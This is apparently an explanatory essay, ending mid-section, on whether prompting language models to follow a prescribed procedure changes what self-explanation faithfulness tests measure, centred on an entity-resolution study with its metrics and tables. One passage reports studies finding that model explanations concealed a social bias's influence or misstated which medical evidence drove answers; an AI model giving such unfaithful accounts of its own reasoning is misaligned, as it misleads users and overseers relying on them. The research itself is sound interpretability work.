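# Eliciting versus instructing language-model self-explanations: does prescribing the procedure change what is measured?

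## What is the difference between eliciting and instructing a self-explanation?

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to a prompt. When the reply explains the model's own output, that explanation is called a self-explanation. Models often include one without being asked. *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* (Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues, 2023) reproduces an exchange in which a user asked only whether a film review was positive or negative. ChatGPT answered that it seemed positive and cited phrases such as "gorgeously elaborate".

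Self-explanations are appealing largely because they require few queries. The older way to explain a model's answer is a post-hoc method, an algorithm outside the model that changes the input, queries the model again after each change, and works out from the new answers which parts of the input mattered. A self-explanation arrives in the same reply as the answer, or in one more, but it is not guaranteed to describe what the answer depended on. Researchers therefore test self-explanations, using prompts that either let the model choose how to explain its answer or prescribe a method.

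Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) named these two options in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* Eliciting means asking for an explanation of a stated type without saying how to compute it. Instructing means also prescribing the steps or algorithm that should produce it. Their study only elicits explanations, and they argue that instructing would have measured something else.

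### One pair of records, two types of explanation

Entity resolution is the task of deciding whether two records describe the same thing, for instance whether two shops are listing one and the same camera. The model receives both records and answers "match" or "no match". Teofili and colleagues use this pair as their example:

- Record u: "Model: Nikon D850, Sensor: Full-frame CMOS"
- Record v: "Model: Nikon D750, Sensor: CMOS"

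The model's answer is "no match".

A feature attribution is an explanation that gives each part of the input a score for its contribution to the output. The parts can be whole attributes (everything in the "Model" field, say) or tokens, which in this study means single words. For the Nikon pair an attribution by attribute might look like this:

| Attribute value | Score |
|---|---|
| Model: Nikon D750 (record v) | 0.7 |
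| Model: Nikon D850 (record u) | 0.6 |
| Sensor: Full-frame CMOS (record u) | 0.2 |
| Sensor: CMOS (record v) | 0.01 |

By token, the example has 0.8 for "D850", 0.6 for "D750" and 0.1 for "Full-frame". (The paper's commentary on the attribute scores names the model field of record u as the most relevant value, although the scores put record v's on top. The numbers are made up to show the format, so nothing hangs on it.)

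A counterfactual explanation is an edited version of the input that is meant to change the model's output. Here, replacing one word in record u, "D850", with "D750" should flip the answer to "match". *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes an attribution as words that support the prediction and a counterfactual as a text that contradicts it.

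After the edit, both records read "Nikon D750", but one still has "Full-frame CMOS" where the other has only "CMOS". The only way to find out whether the model would now answer "match" is to feed the edited pair back to it. The share of counterfactual explanations that change the model's output on this test is called their validity, or flip rate.

Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, illustrate the check with a job application. They asked Llama2, an openly available model, whether a candidate with a biology degree suited a senior software post, and it answered "no". They then asked for an edit to the résumé, of five words or less, that would change the answer to "yes", and the model changed the degree to computer science. Given the edited résumé in a new session, it answered "yes". The new session matters, since in the old one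 the model might say "yes" only because the conversation had already called for that answer.

### Faithful and merely plausible explanations

*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) calls an explanation plausible if it is consistent with human reasoning and understanding, and faithful if it accurately represents the model's reasoning. Faithfulness is therefore how well an explanation reflects what the model's output depended on.

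The Nikon attribution is plausible because the model number shows whether two records describe the same camera. But if the model answered "no match" only because one record contains the word "Full-frame" and the other doesn't, the same table of scores would look just as plausible and would be wrong about how the model reached its answer.

*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, 2025) found such cases by measuring which concepts in a question influenced a model's answer and comparing them with the concepts that its explanation implied were influential. On a social bias task, some explanations hid the influence of the bias. On medical questions, some were misleading about which evidence had influenced the answer.

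Faithfulness depends on how the model reached its answer, not on whether the answer is right. If a model wrongly matched the two cameras because both records contain "Nikon", an explanation that gave "Nikon" the highest score would be faithful, and it would help someone find the cause of the error.

No one can look up a model's true reasons for an answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, describes the available tests of faithfulness as proxies that rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of it. One proxy is to check whether a counterfactual flips the answer, and another is to delete the features with the highest attribution scores and see whether the model's answers get worse. A third kind of test, which measures whether self-explanations help predict a model's behaviour, gives more encouraging results than Matton's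 cases. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that other models predicted a model's behaviour better when they had its self-explanations. For the best-performing models, the explanations corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions. A self-explanation can therefore be informative without being reliable enough to accept unchecked.

### The same request with and without a method

Two invented prompts for the Nikon pair illustrate the difference between eliciting and instructing. This one elicits:

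> Do these two records describe the same product? Answer yes or no, and give your confidence from 0 to 1. Then give each attribute value a score from 0 to 1 for how much it contributed to your answer.
>
> Record 1: Model: Nikon D850, Sensor: Full-frame CMOS
>
> Record 2: Model: Nikon D750, Sensor: CMOS

This one instructs:

> Do these two records describe the same product? Answer yes or no, and give your confidence from 0 to 1. Then give each attribute value a score from 0 to 1 for how much it contributed to your answer. Compute the scores as follows. Remove one attribute value, judge the shortened records afresh, and record how far your confidence in the original answer changes. Put the value back and go on to the next one. The recorded change is the score.
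>
> Record 1: Model: Nikon D850, Sensor: Full-frame CMOS
>
> Record 2: Model: Nikon D750, Sensor: CMOS

Both prompts request the same kind of explanation in the same format, and the four scores alone don't show which prompt produced them. The extra sentences in the instructing prompt describe occlusion, one of the simplest post-hoc methods, which Huang and colleagues define for text as the change in the model's prediction when one word is removed. Usually, a separate program deletes the word, sends the shortened text to the model and calculates the change in the prediction. Under the instructing prompt, the model has to carry out these steps itself, in writing, and no program checks that it did.

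When a model is told to follow a procedure, we can also measure adherence, meaning whether it carried out the steps. Adherence is distinct from faithfulness. A model could skip every removal, write down four plausible scores, and happen to identify what its answer depended on, in which case the scores would be faithful even though it hadn't followed the procedure. It could also carry out each removal carefully but misjudge its own response to the shortened records, and so give unfaithful scores.

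Researchers were eliciting self-explanations before the practice had that label. Huang and colleagues asked ChatGPT to give every word of a film review an importance score between −1 and 1, but did not tell it how to derive the scores. *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models* (2024) asked for the words that were most important for a classification and, in a separate chat, for a version of the text that changed as few words as possible but would have led to a different decision. It did not prescribe a procedure for either request.

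Prescriptions can also be much simpler than the removal loop. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) examines rationale-guided prompting, which tells the model to name the parts of the input behind its answer and then edit only those parts. For the Nikon pair, a model that named "D850" could then change only that.

### The argument that instructing measures something else

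Teofili and colleagues make their case in a single paragraph. Spelled out, with one premise that they leave unstated, it runs:

1. A self-explanation is what the model produces of its own accord alongside its answer. The user may name the type of explanation but invokes no algorithm to compute it.
2. A prompt that prescribes a method puts an outside procedure in place of whatever the model would have done, or at least mixes the two.
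3. A score for faithfulness or validity describes whatever process produced the explanation. (This is the unstated one.)
4. So the score of an instructed explanation belongs to a different object. In the paper's words, it measures "the model's ability to execute a prescribed procedure", and tells us little about how reliable the model's explanations are when it is left alone.

The argument's opening premise is a definition of self-explanation. If a self-explanation has to be free of any prescribed method, then an instructed explanation is excluded by definition, which nearly establishes the conclusion. Others define the term more broadly. Madsen and colleagues use it because models produce these explanations themselves and use them to justify their own behaviour, which is just as true of a model working through a removal loop. The broad definition is better because it doesn't settle the question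 in advance. Under it, elicited and instructed explanations are both self-explanations, so the argument has to show that they differ in a way that matters for measurement.

People who ask a chatbot why it gave an answer do not normally tell it what procedure to follow. A researcher who wants to know whether those people get reliable explanations should test the model under similar conditions, because a high score obtained with a prescribed removal loop would be poor evidence about the explanations they get. An engineer who controls the prompt and wants the most faithful explanation the model can give in one call should measure the instructed explanation instead.

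The claim about replacement is weaker. It assumes that the model complies, but if a model ignores the removal loop and writes down its usual scores, the instruction has replaced nothing. It also assumes that there was an undisturbed process to replace. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, point out that asking a model to explain its prediction may influence the decision, since studies have found that the request can change accuracy. If so, the eliciting prompt interferes too, though presumably less.

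Teofili and colleagues also blur a distinction when they write that prescribing a method would conflate it with the model's "native reasoning". The way a model explains its answer without a prescribed method is separate from the way it reached that answer, so an explanation can be entirely native and still unfaithful. Eliciting preserves the model's default way of explaining, and the faithfulness test checks whether that default has anything to do with the reasoning behind the answer.

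### Two claims that need separate support

The claim that prescribing a method changes the object of study is conceptual. It has to rest on definitions and arguments like those just given, and no experiment alone could overturn it. Suppose both Nikon prompts returned 0.7 for "Model: Nikon D750". The elicited 0.7 would still be evidence about what the model does by default, and the instructed 0.7 would be evidence about what it does when the prompt prescribes a removal loop.

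The empirical claim is that explanations come out different, or score differently, when the prompt prescribes steps. This could be false even if the conceptual claim is true, and a difference in results wouldn't be enough to establish the conceptual claim, because results can change for other reasons. Teofili and colleagues compared the rankings of attributes that models gave under a plain prompt with those they gave when asked to reason step by step first. Neither prompt prescribed a way to compute the scores. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the average agreement was 0.63 for ChatGPT-5, 0.36 for Claude-4.6-Sonnet and 0.29 for LLaMA-3.1-8B. If rewording an eliciting prompt can change the rankings this much, a difference between an eliciting and an instructing prompt should be attributed to the prescribed steps only if it is larger than the usual variation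 between eliciting prompts.

In the preprint, Teofili and colleagues went beyond the conceptual claim and called the distinction "meaningful in practice". They based this on procedure descriptions, which are models' answers when asked how they computed their explanations. These descriptions were largely inconsistent from one model to another. The finding covers only elicited explanations, and the study has no condition with prescribed steps for comparison. The version in the *Proceedings of the VLDB Endowment* includes the conceptual claim but neither the quoted sentence nor the experiment.

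To support the empirical claim, a study would have to run the same model on the same inputs and ask for the same type of explanation in the same format, with and without the prescribed steps. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* comes closer to this. With rationale-guided prompting, the edits became smaller and more like the ones humans would point to, but less faithful to the model's own decisions.

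## How much of the procedure does an eliciting prompt already fix?

An eliciting prompt leaves the method open but still has to fix many other things. The prompt for the Nikon pair specifies the type of explanation, sets the score range, roughly defines what a score means, and puts the answer before the scores. Any of these choices might change what the model writes. The table lists what a prompt can fix, roughly from least to most intrusive.

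| What the prompt fixes | Example | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about an explanation | A user asks only whether a film review is positive, and ChatGPT quotes phrases anyway | Huang and colleagues |
| Explanation type | "What is the most important phrase influencing your assessment?" | *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models* |
| Output format | A Python list with a score to three decimals for every word | Huang and colleagues |
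| Meaning of the score | How much a feature contributes to the matching decision | Teofili and colleagues |
| Constraints on the result | Change as few words as possible | *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models* |
| Order | Scores before the classification, or after it | Huang and colleagues |
| Worked examples | Ten record pairs with finished explanations | Teofili and colleagues |
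| Sub-steps | Name the parts behind the answer, then edit only those | Rationale-guided prompting |
| A whole algorithm | Remove each value, judge again, record the change | The invented Nikon prompt |

Real prompts often fix some parts of the procedure and leave others open. Huang and colleagues specified the format to three decimal places but left the method entirely to the model. Rationale-guided prompting fixes two steps but doesn't tell the model how to find the parts that mattered.

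A prompt that asks only for a "counterfactual explanation" doesn't specify which kind the researcher means. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes that the term has many different uses, and coins a narrower term for finding what in a prompt leads the generated text to show some characteristic. To reduce the ambiguity, prompts tend to add a definition, which can also imply a method.

Suppose the Nikon prompt defined a score as "how far your confidence would fall if this value were missing". The right answer would then be the quantity that occlusion computes, and the obvious way to get it would be to remove the values, even though the prompt contains no instruction to do so. Teofili and colleagues instead define a score as how much the model perceives a feature to contribute to the decision, which doesn't specify a formula.

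A loose definition creates its own problem, because the scores may not all measure the same thing. Huang and colleagues asked ChatGPT how important each word was, but described the ends of the scale as negative and positive sentiment. The scores seem to mix the two. In a review that praised a "wonderful portrait of a conflicted soldier", the word "conflicted" got −0.5 when the scores came before the classification, which makes sense as sentiment, but 0.8 when they came after it, which makes sense only as importance.

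### The three prompts of Teofili and colleagues

Teofili and colleagues used three prompts, and they count all three as eliciting.

Their zero-shot prompt describes the two explanation types, specifies a structured reply with a yes-or-no answer, a table of scores and a table of counterfactual values, and then gives the two records. If the model fills in the reply in that order, it can use its scores to choose what to edit in the counterfactual, though the prompt doesn't instruct it to.

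The chain-of-thought prompt asks for written reasoning steps that lead up to the prediction. This puts some of the explanation before the answer, but the prompt doesn't prescribe what the steps should be.

The in-context learning prompt adds ten solved examples to the zero-shot prompt, five of matching pairs and five of non-matching pairs. Each example includes a finished feature attribution and counterfactual.

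This last prompt probably does not leave the method open as the other two do. Suppose that in all ten examples, the values that differ between the records have high scores and the values that match have scores near zero. A language model could infer this rule, even though the prompt never states it, and give high scores to the two model numbers in the Nikon pair. It could likewise learn a construction method from the counterfactuals if every non-matching example is turned into a match by copying one value from the other record.

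ChatGPT's scores were suspiciously round, so Huang and colleagues tried giving it four solved examples with finer scores, such as 0.691, which they had made up from their own intuitions. The new scores were less round, but some were copied from the examples. "Great" had 0.825 in an example and got 0.825 in the new review, and "the" had 0.033 and got 0.033 each time it appeared. Of the 25 words and punctuation marks in that review, 15 got exactly 0.033, including "absolute" and "game", which hadn't appeared in the examples, and "have", which had 0.155 in one. Huang and colleagues dropped the examples from their main experiment because they thought an explanation should reflect the model's own reasoning and not someone else's.

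What a high score for the in-context prompt means therefore depends on where the ten finished explanations came from. Teofili and colleagues don't report this in the paper, and their code repository's README covers only how to install and run the software. There are at least three possibilities. If the researchers wrote the explanations by hand, the examples convey human intuitions about what makes two products the same. If a post-hoc method produced them, the model is imitating an algorithm's results, which is close to being instructed to follow that algorithm. If they are the model's own zero-shot explanations, they mostly reinforce what it does by default.

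### How much the explanations changed

Teofili and colleagues compared the three prompts on ten datasets with Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between two rankings. Take every pair of features and check whether both rankings put them in the same order. Then, leaving ties aside:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / all pairs

The Nikon records have four attribute values, which form six pairs. If two prompts produce the same ranking except that the top two values are swapped, five pairs agree, one is reversed, and tau is 4/6, or 0.67. With two reversed pairs tau drops to 0.33, and with three it is 0, the average for unrelated rankings.

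These are the averages for rankings of attributes:

| Model | Zero-shot vs chain-of-thought | Zero-shot vs in-context | Chain-of-thought vs in-context |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.37 |

Changing the prompt reversed a little under a fifth of the pairs for ChatGPT-5 and about a third for Claude, where chance would reverse half. On individual datasets, Claude's and Llama's agreement scores were often between 0 and 0.5, although Llama's chain-of-thought and in-context rankings agreed about as well as ChatGPT-5's. In nearly every comparison, agreement was lowest on a synthetic dataset with 105 text attributes per record, where no model scored above 0.24.

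Random variation in the output is probably not the main cause of the disagreement. Teofili and colleagues set the temperature, which controls randomness, to 0, and their averages varied by less than 5% over five runs. But they don't report how closely two runs of the same prompt agree, which would be the natural baseline. Ties may explain some of the disagreement on the large synthetic records, because models tend to give round numbers, and a model that gives the same score to a hundred attributes hasn't ranked them.

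The counterfactuals also changed. Their similarity was measured by the cosine between the words of two explanations, with rarer words counting for more and 1 meaning the same mix of words. The averages ran from 0.71 to 0.76 for ChatGPT-5, 0.57 to 0.75 for Llama and 0.56 to 0.58 for Claude. This scale isn't comparable with tau, even though the values look higher. Two light edits of the same pair of records share most of their words whichever value they change, so 0.56 is quite low.

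The size of the units scored mattered even more than the style of prompt. Teofili and colleagues asked separately for scores by attribute and by word, averaged the word scores within each attribute, and compared the two rankings. The rank correlation (tau) was often close to zero. Averaging is crude, since it dilutes a single decisive word in a long product title, but the choice of unit, which can look like a formatting detail, evidently affects the result.

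### Did the better-scoring prompts produce better explanations?

The prompts also affected the explanations' faithfulness and validity scores. Teofili and colleagues measure faithfulness by gradually deleting the highest-scoring features. A lower score is better, because performance should collapse early if the ranking is faithful. For validity, higher is better. Each cell gives the averages for zero-shot, chain-of-thought and in-context prompts, in that order.

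| Model | Faithfulness, attributes | Faithfulness, words | Validity, attributes | Validity, words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 0.23 / 0.24 / 0.15 | 0.17 / 0.13 / 0.14 | 0.71 / 0.79 / 0.81 | 0.73 / 0.76 / 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.29 / 0.32 / 0.21 | 0.29 / 0.21 / 0.20 | 0.71 / 0.79 / 0.81 | 0.62 / 0.65 / 0.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.21 / 0.23 / 0.18 | 0.18 / 0.19 / 0.13 | 0.79 / 0.82 / 0.83 | 0.75 / 0.76 / 0.78 |

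Teofili and colleagues report that for ChatGPT-5 and Llama, chain-of-thought and in-context prompts both significantly beat zero-shot prompts on attribute-level faithfulness and validity, but that these differences largely disappear at the word level. In-context prompts significantly beat chain-of-thought prompts only for ChatGPT-5, and only at the attribute level. For Claude, only two of the twelve comparisons were significant. In-context prompts beat zero-shot prompts on word-level faithfulness and on attribute-level validity.

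Average faithfulness by attribute is slightly worse with chain-of-thought than with zero-shot for both models, which contradicts the reported improvement. A value of 0.90 on one restaurant dataset strongly affects Llama's average, but no similar outlier explains ChatGPT-5's. The attribute validity figures for ChatGPT-5 and Llama are identical on every dataset and for every prompt, which is hardly possible for two such different models, so one set is probably a copying error.

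The evidence for a gain from worked examples is stronger. ChatGPT-5's faithfulness by attribute improved on all ten datasets when the prompt included worked examples. The reported p-value, below 0.001, looks too low, since a paired t-test on the ten published averages gives about 0.03.

The most successful of the three prompts comes closest to prescribing a method, but this doesn't prove that the models learned a scoring rule from its examples. The examples also contain correct answers, and seeing ten solved matching problems might change how a model matches records as well as how it explains itself. A fourth prompt with the ten labelled pairs but no explanations would separate the two effects.

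Claude's rankings changed a great deal from prompt to prompt, but its faithfulness scores hardly changed. Huang and colleagues had found the same pattern three years earlier. Several rankings may be about equally good. For example, a product's title and model number might both identify it, so that removing either one does similar damage. Or the test may be too coarse to tell a good ranking from a mediocre one.

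### Order and format in the 2023 experiments

Huang and colleagues tested ChatGPT on 100 sentences from film reviews. They varied the order of the tasks and the form of the explanation, both of which a prompt has to fix. The model either scored the words before classifying the review (explain-then-predict) or classified it first (predict-then-explain). The explanation was either a score for every word or only the top k words, with k at about a fifth of the sentence's length.

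Asking for an explanation changed ChatGPT's answers. It classified 92% of the reviews correctly when no explanation was required, 88% when it explained after answering, and 85% when it explained first. With the top-k format, the last two figures were 83% and 80%. The sample is so small that a three-point difference is only three reviews, but the drop from 92% to 80% is harder to dismiss. Accuracy fell even when the answer came before the explanation, so the extra instructions alone seem to have had an effect.

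The order also affected how finely ChatGPT graded the words. The prompts specified three decimals, and the model wrote numbers like 0.500, but this format didn't make its judgments any more precise. The average sentence had 18.2 words but only 2.72 distinct scores when the explanation came first, and 5.69 when it came second.

Huang and colleagues had trouble getting scores in a consistent layout, and settled on Python lists because ChatGPT followed that format best. They worried that such unnatural output might make the scores less faithful to the model's reasoning, so they added the top-k prompts, worded as naturally as they could. The top-k words did slightly better on some tests and no better on others. This comparison doesn't cleanly test their concern, because the top-k prompts also changed the accuracy and asked for words in order from most to least positive, which again mixes up sentiment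 and importance.

The comparison with post-hoc methods was similarly inconclusive. Huang and colleagues used occlusion and LIME. LIME removes random sets of words, records how the prediction changes, and fits a linear regression to divide the change among the words. When the researchers removed the words that each method ranked highest, the model's predicted score fell by an average of 0.27 for self-explanations made after the answer, 0.27 for LIME and 0.20 for occlusion. LIME did best by a small margin on a test that kept only the top words, and occlusion flipped the most answers when they removed only the top word. LIME needed an average of 183 altered sentences and about 20 minutes per explanation.

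Huang and colleagues suggest self-explanations as a cheaper substitute for LIME, but their results don't establish that the two are equally good. The different methods often disagreed about which words mattered. When explanations came first, removing a single word left ChatGPT's prediction exactly the same for 82.6% of words. Huang and colleagues point out that tests based on changes in the prediction can't distinguish much under those conditions.

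### When the prompt leaves the target open

For counterfactuals, a prompt can also fix which answer the edit should produce. *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models* instead prompted three small open models to "flip" their assessment, without naming a new label. On film reviews, where there are only two labels and "flip" is therefore unambiguous, this worked well for the two larger models, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, with flip rates of 95% and 94%.

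On food recall notices, which the models had to sort into six kinds of hazard, the same two models scored only 41% and 29%. They found the important words but didn't change them usefully. Gemma tended to put "salmonella" in bold, while Llama replaced it with "e. coli", which is also a biological hazard and so leaves the answer unchanged. The models were also much worse at classifying the recalls, so the task itself may account for part of the gap. Still, the study plausibly suggests that naming the target class in the prompt might have improved validity. This would make the request more specific but leave the choice of edits to the model.

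The study calls prompt tuning essential for counterfactuals, but it used one prompt that worked across its tasks and didn't test alternatives. It also criticises Huang and colleagues for asking for an importance score for every word, which it says language models aren't designed to produce. But its own prompt asked for as many important phrases as human annotators had marked, so their annotations determined the length of each explanation.

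### Is there a native explanation to elicit?

One objection to the distinction between eliciting and instructing is that no prompt is neutral if order, format, definitions and examples all change the explanation. "What the LLM produces naturally", as Teofili and colleagues put it, would then not refer to any one thing. Huang and colleagues came close to this view in 2023. They argued that giving the same model two different prompts effectively produces two different models, and declined to compare explanations given before the answer with those given after it.

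This seems right as a criticism of the word "native". Claude's three sets of rankings differ substantially, and there is no reason to call the zero-shot set the real one. A table that scores every attribute also isn't a very natural form of explanation. When ChatGPT explained a film review without being asked, it quoted three phrases and gave no numbers.

But the distinction between eliciting and instructing depends only on whether a prompt leaves the method open or prescribes it, so it doesn't require a neutral prompt. A prompt leaves the method open if two models could do everything it asks and still compute their explanations by different methods. Prompts that ask for a Python list, limit edits or name a target class meet this test, but the removal loop doesn't, because a model that skipped the removals would be disobeying the prompt. Rationale-guided prompting falls in between, since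 it fixes the order of the work but leaves the most important step, finding what mattered, to the model.

A single eliciting prompt cannot reveal a model's default way of explaining, because an elicited explanation is evidence about the model under that particular prompt. If a researcher wants to make a more general claim about the model, it is sensible to use several prompts that leave the method open and report how much the results vary. The amount of variation will differ between cases, and Madsen and colleagues found their own results robust to changes of prompt. Teofili and colleagues take a similar approach in Ellmer, a hybrid method that uses self-explanations to narrow down what a post-hoc method has to search. Ellmer collects the top features from all three prompts and keeps the most frequent ones, which would make little sense if one prompt gave the true explanation.

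The in-context prompt is a poor baseline, although it technically passes the check because a model could match the style of ten examples in many ways. Examples can push a model towards one scoring rule as firmly as an explicit instruction, and we can't identify that rule if we don't know who or what wrote them. The zero-shot and chain-of-thought prompts are better starting points for comparing eliciting with instructing.

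## What does the score of an elicited explanation measure?

To compare an eliciting prompt with an instructing one, a researcher needs a way to score the explanations each produces. Most tests change the input in the way the explanation suggests, query the model again and check whether the answer changes as it should.

### Deleting the top-ranked features

Teofili and colleagues test feature attributions by deletion. For every pair of records in a dataset, they rank the features by score, remove the top 10%, and ask the model whether the shortened records match. They repeat this with the top 20%, 33%, 50%, 70% and 90%. Each time they calculate F1, a measure of accuracy that penalises both false matches and missed ones:

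F1 = 2 × correct matches / (2 × correct matches + false matches + missed matches)

The faithfulness score is the area under the curve of F1 against the share of features removed. Lower scores are better because, if a ranking is faithful, the first deletions remove what the answers depended on, so F1 collapses early and the area is small.

Here are two invented rankings for the same model and dataset:

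| Share removed | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1, ranking A | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 |
| F1, ranking B | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.41 |

The area of each strip is its width times the average of the F1 values on either side. For ranking A, the first strip is 0.1 × (0.6 + 0.4)/2 = 0.05. The others are 0.039, 0.0255, 0.01 and 0, for a total of about 0.12. Ranking A is much more faithful than ranking B.

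An area calculated this way can't exceed 0.8, because the curve only runs from 0.1 to 0.9. But the paper gives Llama a score of 0.90 on one dataset, so either that number is wrong or Teofili and colleagues scaled the area differently. Rescaling wouldn't change which of two rankings is better, but it would mean the invented scores can't be compared directly with the published ones.

The area also depends on the model's initial accuracy. Llama's F1 on complete camera listings was only 0.62, against 0.97 for ChatGPT-5, so Llama's curve starts lower whatever the quality of its explanations. Even so, its zero-shot faithfulness score on that dataset was a poor 0.55. If the area is scaled to a maximum of 1, Llama's F1 averaged 0.55 over the deletions, so removing the attributes it identified as most important barely lowered its F1.

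A less obvious problem is that F1 normally compares a model's answers with the correct ones. If a model wrongly matches two cameras because both records contain "Nikon", deleting that word would correct the answer and raise F1, so an explanation that faithfully ranked "Nikon" first would get a worse score. Measuring F1 against the model's original answers would avoid this.

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue more broadly that tests based on changing the input rely on assumptions that don't hold for language models, for instance that similar inputs lead to different answers only if the reasoning differs. Removing a comma can change a model's answer, and a model may keep predicting a sentiment after every emotional word has been removed, because it relies on what it learned in training. A poor deletion score could therefore mean that the ranking is wrong or that the model hardly used the records.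 But they acknowledge that in the second case, an attribution that credits the answer to particular words is still misleading.

### Testing counterfactuals

For counterfactuals, Teofili and colleagues use validity, which their preprint writes as:

validity = (1/|D|) Σ 1[ŷ(x′) ≠ ŷ(x)]

D is the set of record pairs, x is an original pair, x′ is the edited pair and ŷ is the model's answer. The bracket equals 1 if the two answers differ and 0 otherwise. If 79 of 100 edits change the answer, validity is 0.79.

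This formula compares the model with itself, so wrong predictions don't cause the same problem. But it ignores the size of the edit. Copying all of record v over record u would make the Nikon records identical, and almost any model would then answer "match". The edit would be valid, but we would learn almost nothing from it about why the model originally answered "no match".

A third measure connects the two types of explanation. It is the share of the total attribution score that falls on the features the counterfactual edits:

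attribution share = sum of the scores of the edited features / sum of all scores

The four Nikon scores add up to 1.51. A counterfactual that edits only the model field of record u, which scored 0.6, gets an attribution share of 0.6/1.51, or 0.40. That looks low, although the edit changes one of the two obviously important values. Editing a single attribute can give a share of at most 0.46 here, while editing all four would give 1.

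Teofili and colleagues therefore add top-k overlap, the fraction of edited features that are among the k highest-scoring ones. For the same edit, it is 0 if k is 1 and 1 if k is 2. Neither measure involves querying the model again. They show whether two self-explanations agree, but explanations that agree could both be wrong.

### Elicited explanations against post-hoc methods

Teofili and colleagues compared self-explanations with three post-hoc methods designed for entity resolution. LEMON produces attributions, Minun produces counterfactuals and CERTA produces both. These are the averages over ten datasets, by attribute, with the range over the three prompts for self-explanations:

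| Measure | Source of the explanation | ChatGPT-5 | Llama 3.1 8B | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness (lower is better) | Self-explanation | 0.15–0.24 | 0.21–0.32 | 0.18–0.23 |
| | LEMON | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| | CERTA | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Validity (higher is better) | Self-explanation | 0.71–0.81 | 0.71–0.81 | 0.79–0.83 |
| | Minun | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| | CERTA | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

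The post-hoc methods do better in every comparison, and Teofili and colleagues report that all the differences are statistically significant. The paper appears to contain other errors besides the duplicated validity scores for ChatGPT-5 and Llama. Llama's post-hoc faithfulness scores by attribute are identical to its scores by word, and ChatGPT-5's scores by word repeat Claude's scores by attribute. The text also gives the validity of self-explanations by attribute as 0.63 to 0.81, but the averages in the paper's figure range from 0.71 to 0.83.

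I wouldn't put much weight on the exact size of the gap, then, but its direction looks safe.

Claude's word-level scores show no sign of duplication. On these scores, the self-explanations averaged between 0.13 and 0.19, compared with 0.06 for LEMON and 0.03 for CERTA.

The post-hoc methods also have a built-in advantage because they change features and query the model, just as the tests do. CERTA keeps copying values from another record until the answer flips, so its perfect validity is almost guaranteed. A model that writes a counterfactual in a single reply can't check it first, so its validity measures how well it predicts its own response to records it hasn't yet judged. About three-quarters of these predictions are right, which is a respectable result.

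At the word level, the hybrid method, Ellmer, starts CERTA's search with only five words that ranked highly in the self-explanations. For Claude, its word-level faithfulness score was 0.05, close to CERTA's 0.03, and its validity was still 1.00. The elicited rankings must therefore contain a good deal of usable information, even though they do poorly when tested directly.

The results on agreement between attributions and counterfactuals are harder to use because the paper's text and figure conflict. The text describes low agreement for ChatGPT-5 and Llama and higher agreement for Claude, but the attribution shares by attribute in the figure are 0.72 to 0.78 for ChatGPT-5, 0.06 to 0.34 for Llama and 0.28 to 0.43 for Claude. According to the text, worked examples also improve agreement for Claude and reduce it for ChatGPT-5, while the figure shows the opposite. Swapping ChatGPT-5 and Claude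 in the text would make it match the figure, but a reader can't tell whether the text or the figure's labels are wrong.

If the figure is right, ChatGPT-5's self-explanations have a higher attribution share than CERTA's explanations of the same model, at 0.49. CERTA does better on top-k overlap, with 0.76 against at most 0.37 for the self-explanations. The claim that post-hoc explanations are more coherent therefore depends partly on which measure one prefers.

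### Earlier consistency checks

Tests like these predate the distinction between eliciting and instructing. Madsen and colleagues called theirs self-consistency checks and applied them to three types of explanation: counterfactuals, feature attribution and redaction. For feature attribution, they asked the model to list the words without which, say, the sentiment of a review would be impossible to determine. They replaced those words with "[REDACTED]" and had the model classify the result in a new session, where it could answer "unknown". If it still gave a sentiment, the explanation failed. For redaction, the model redacted the words itself.

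The score covered only inputs that the model had classified correctly. Otherwise, a model that mistook a positive review for a negative one could pass when asked to make it negative by returning it unchanged.

The results varied widely across five open models and four tasks. The larger Llama2 model gave consistently faithful counterfactuals only for film reviews, and its feature attributions were faithful only on two other tasks, including deciding whether one text follows from another. On film reviews, the most faithful type of explanation was the counterfactual for Llama2, feature attribution for Mistral and redaction for Falcon 40B. These models are now old, so the individual results matter less than the pattern. A comparison between eliciting and instructing that used one model, one task and one type of explanation could easily give a different result if any of these changed.

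Madsen and colleagues caution that a failed check doesn't establish that a model is unable to explain itself, since another prompt might have worked. Passes need similar care, as one of their examples shows. They gave Llama2 a harsh review of a film about the outlaw Ned Kelly and asked it to make the review positive with as few edits as possible. Llama2 instead wrote a new, glowing review and classified it as positive, so the explanation counted as faithful. This result shows that Llama2 can write a review it will classify as positive, but it reveals very little about which words made the original negative.

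### Comparing self-explanations with SHAP values

Another approach is to compare a self-explanation with one computed by a post-hoc method, without a deletion test. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, 2025) did this with four small open models on three financial prediction tasks: bankruptcy, loan repayment and the expiry of professional licences.

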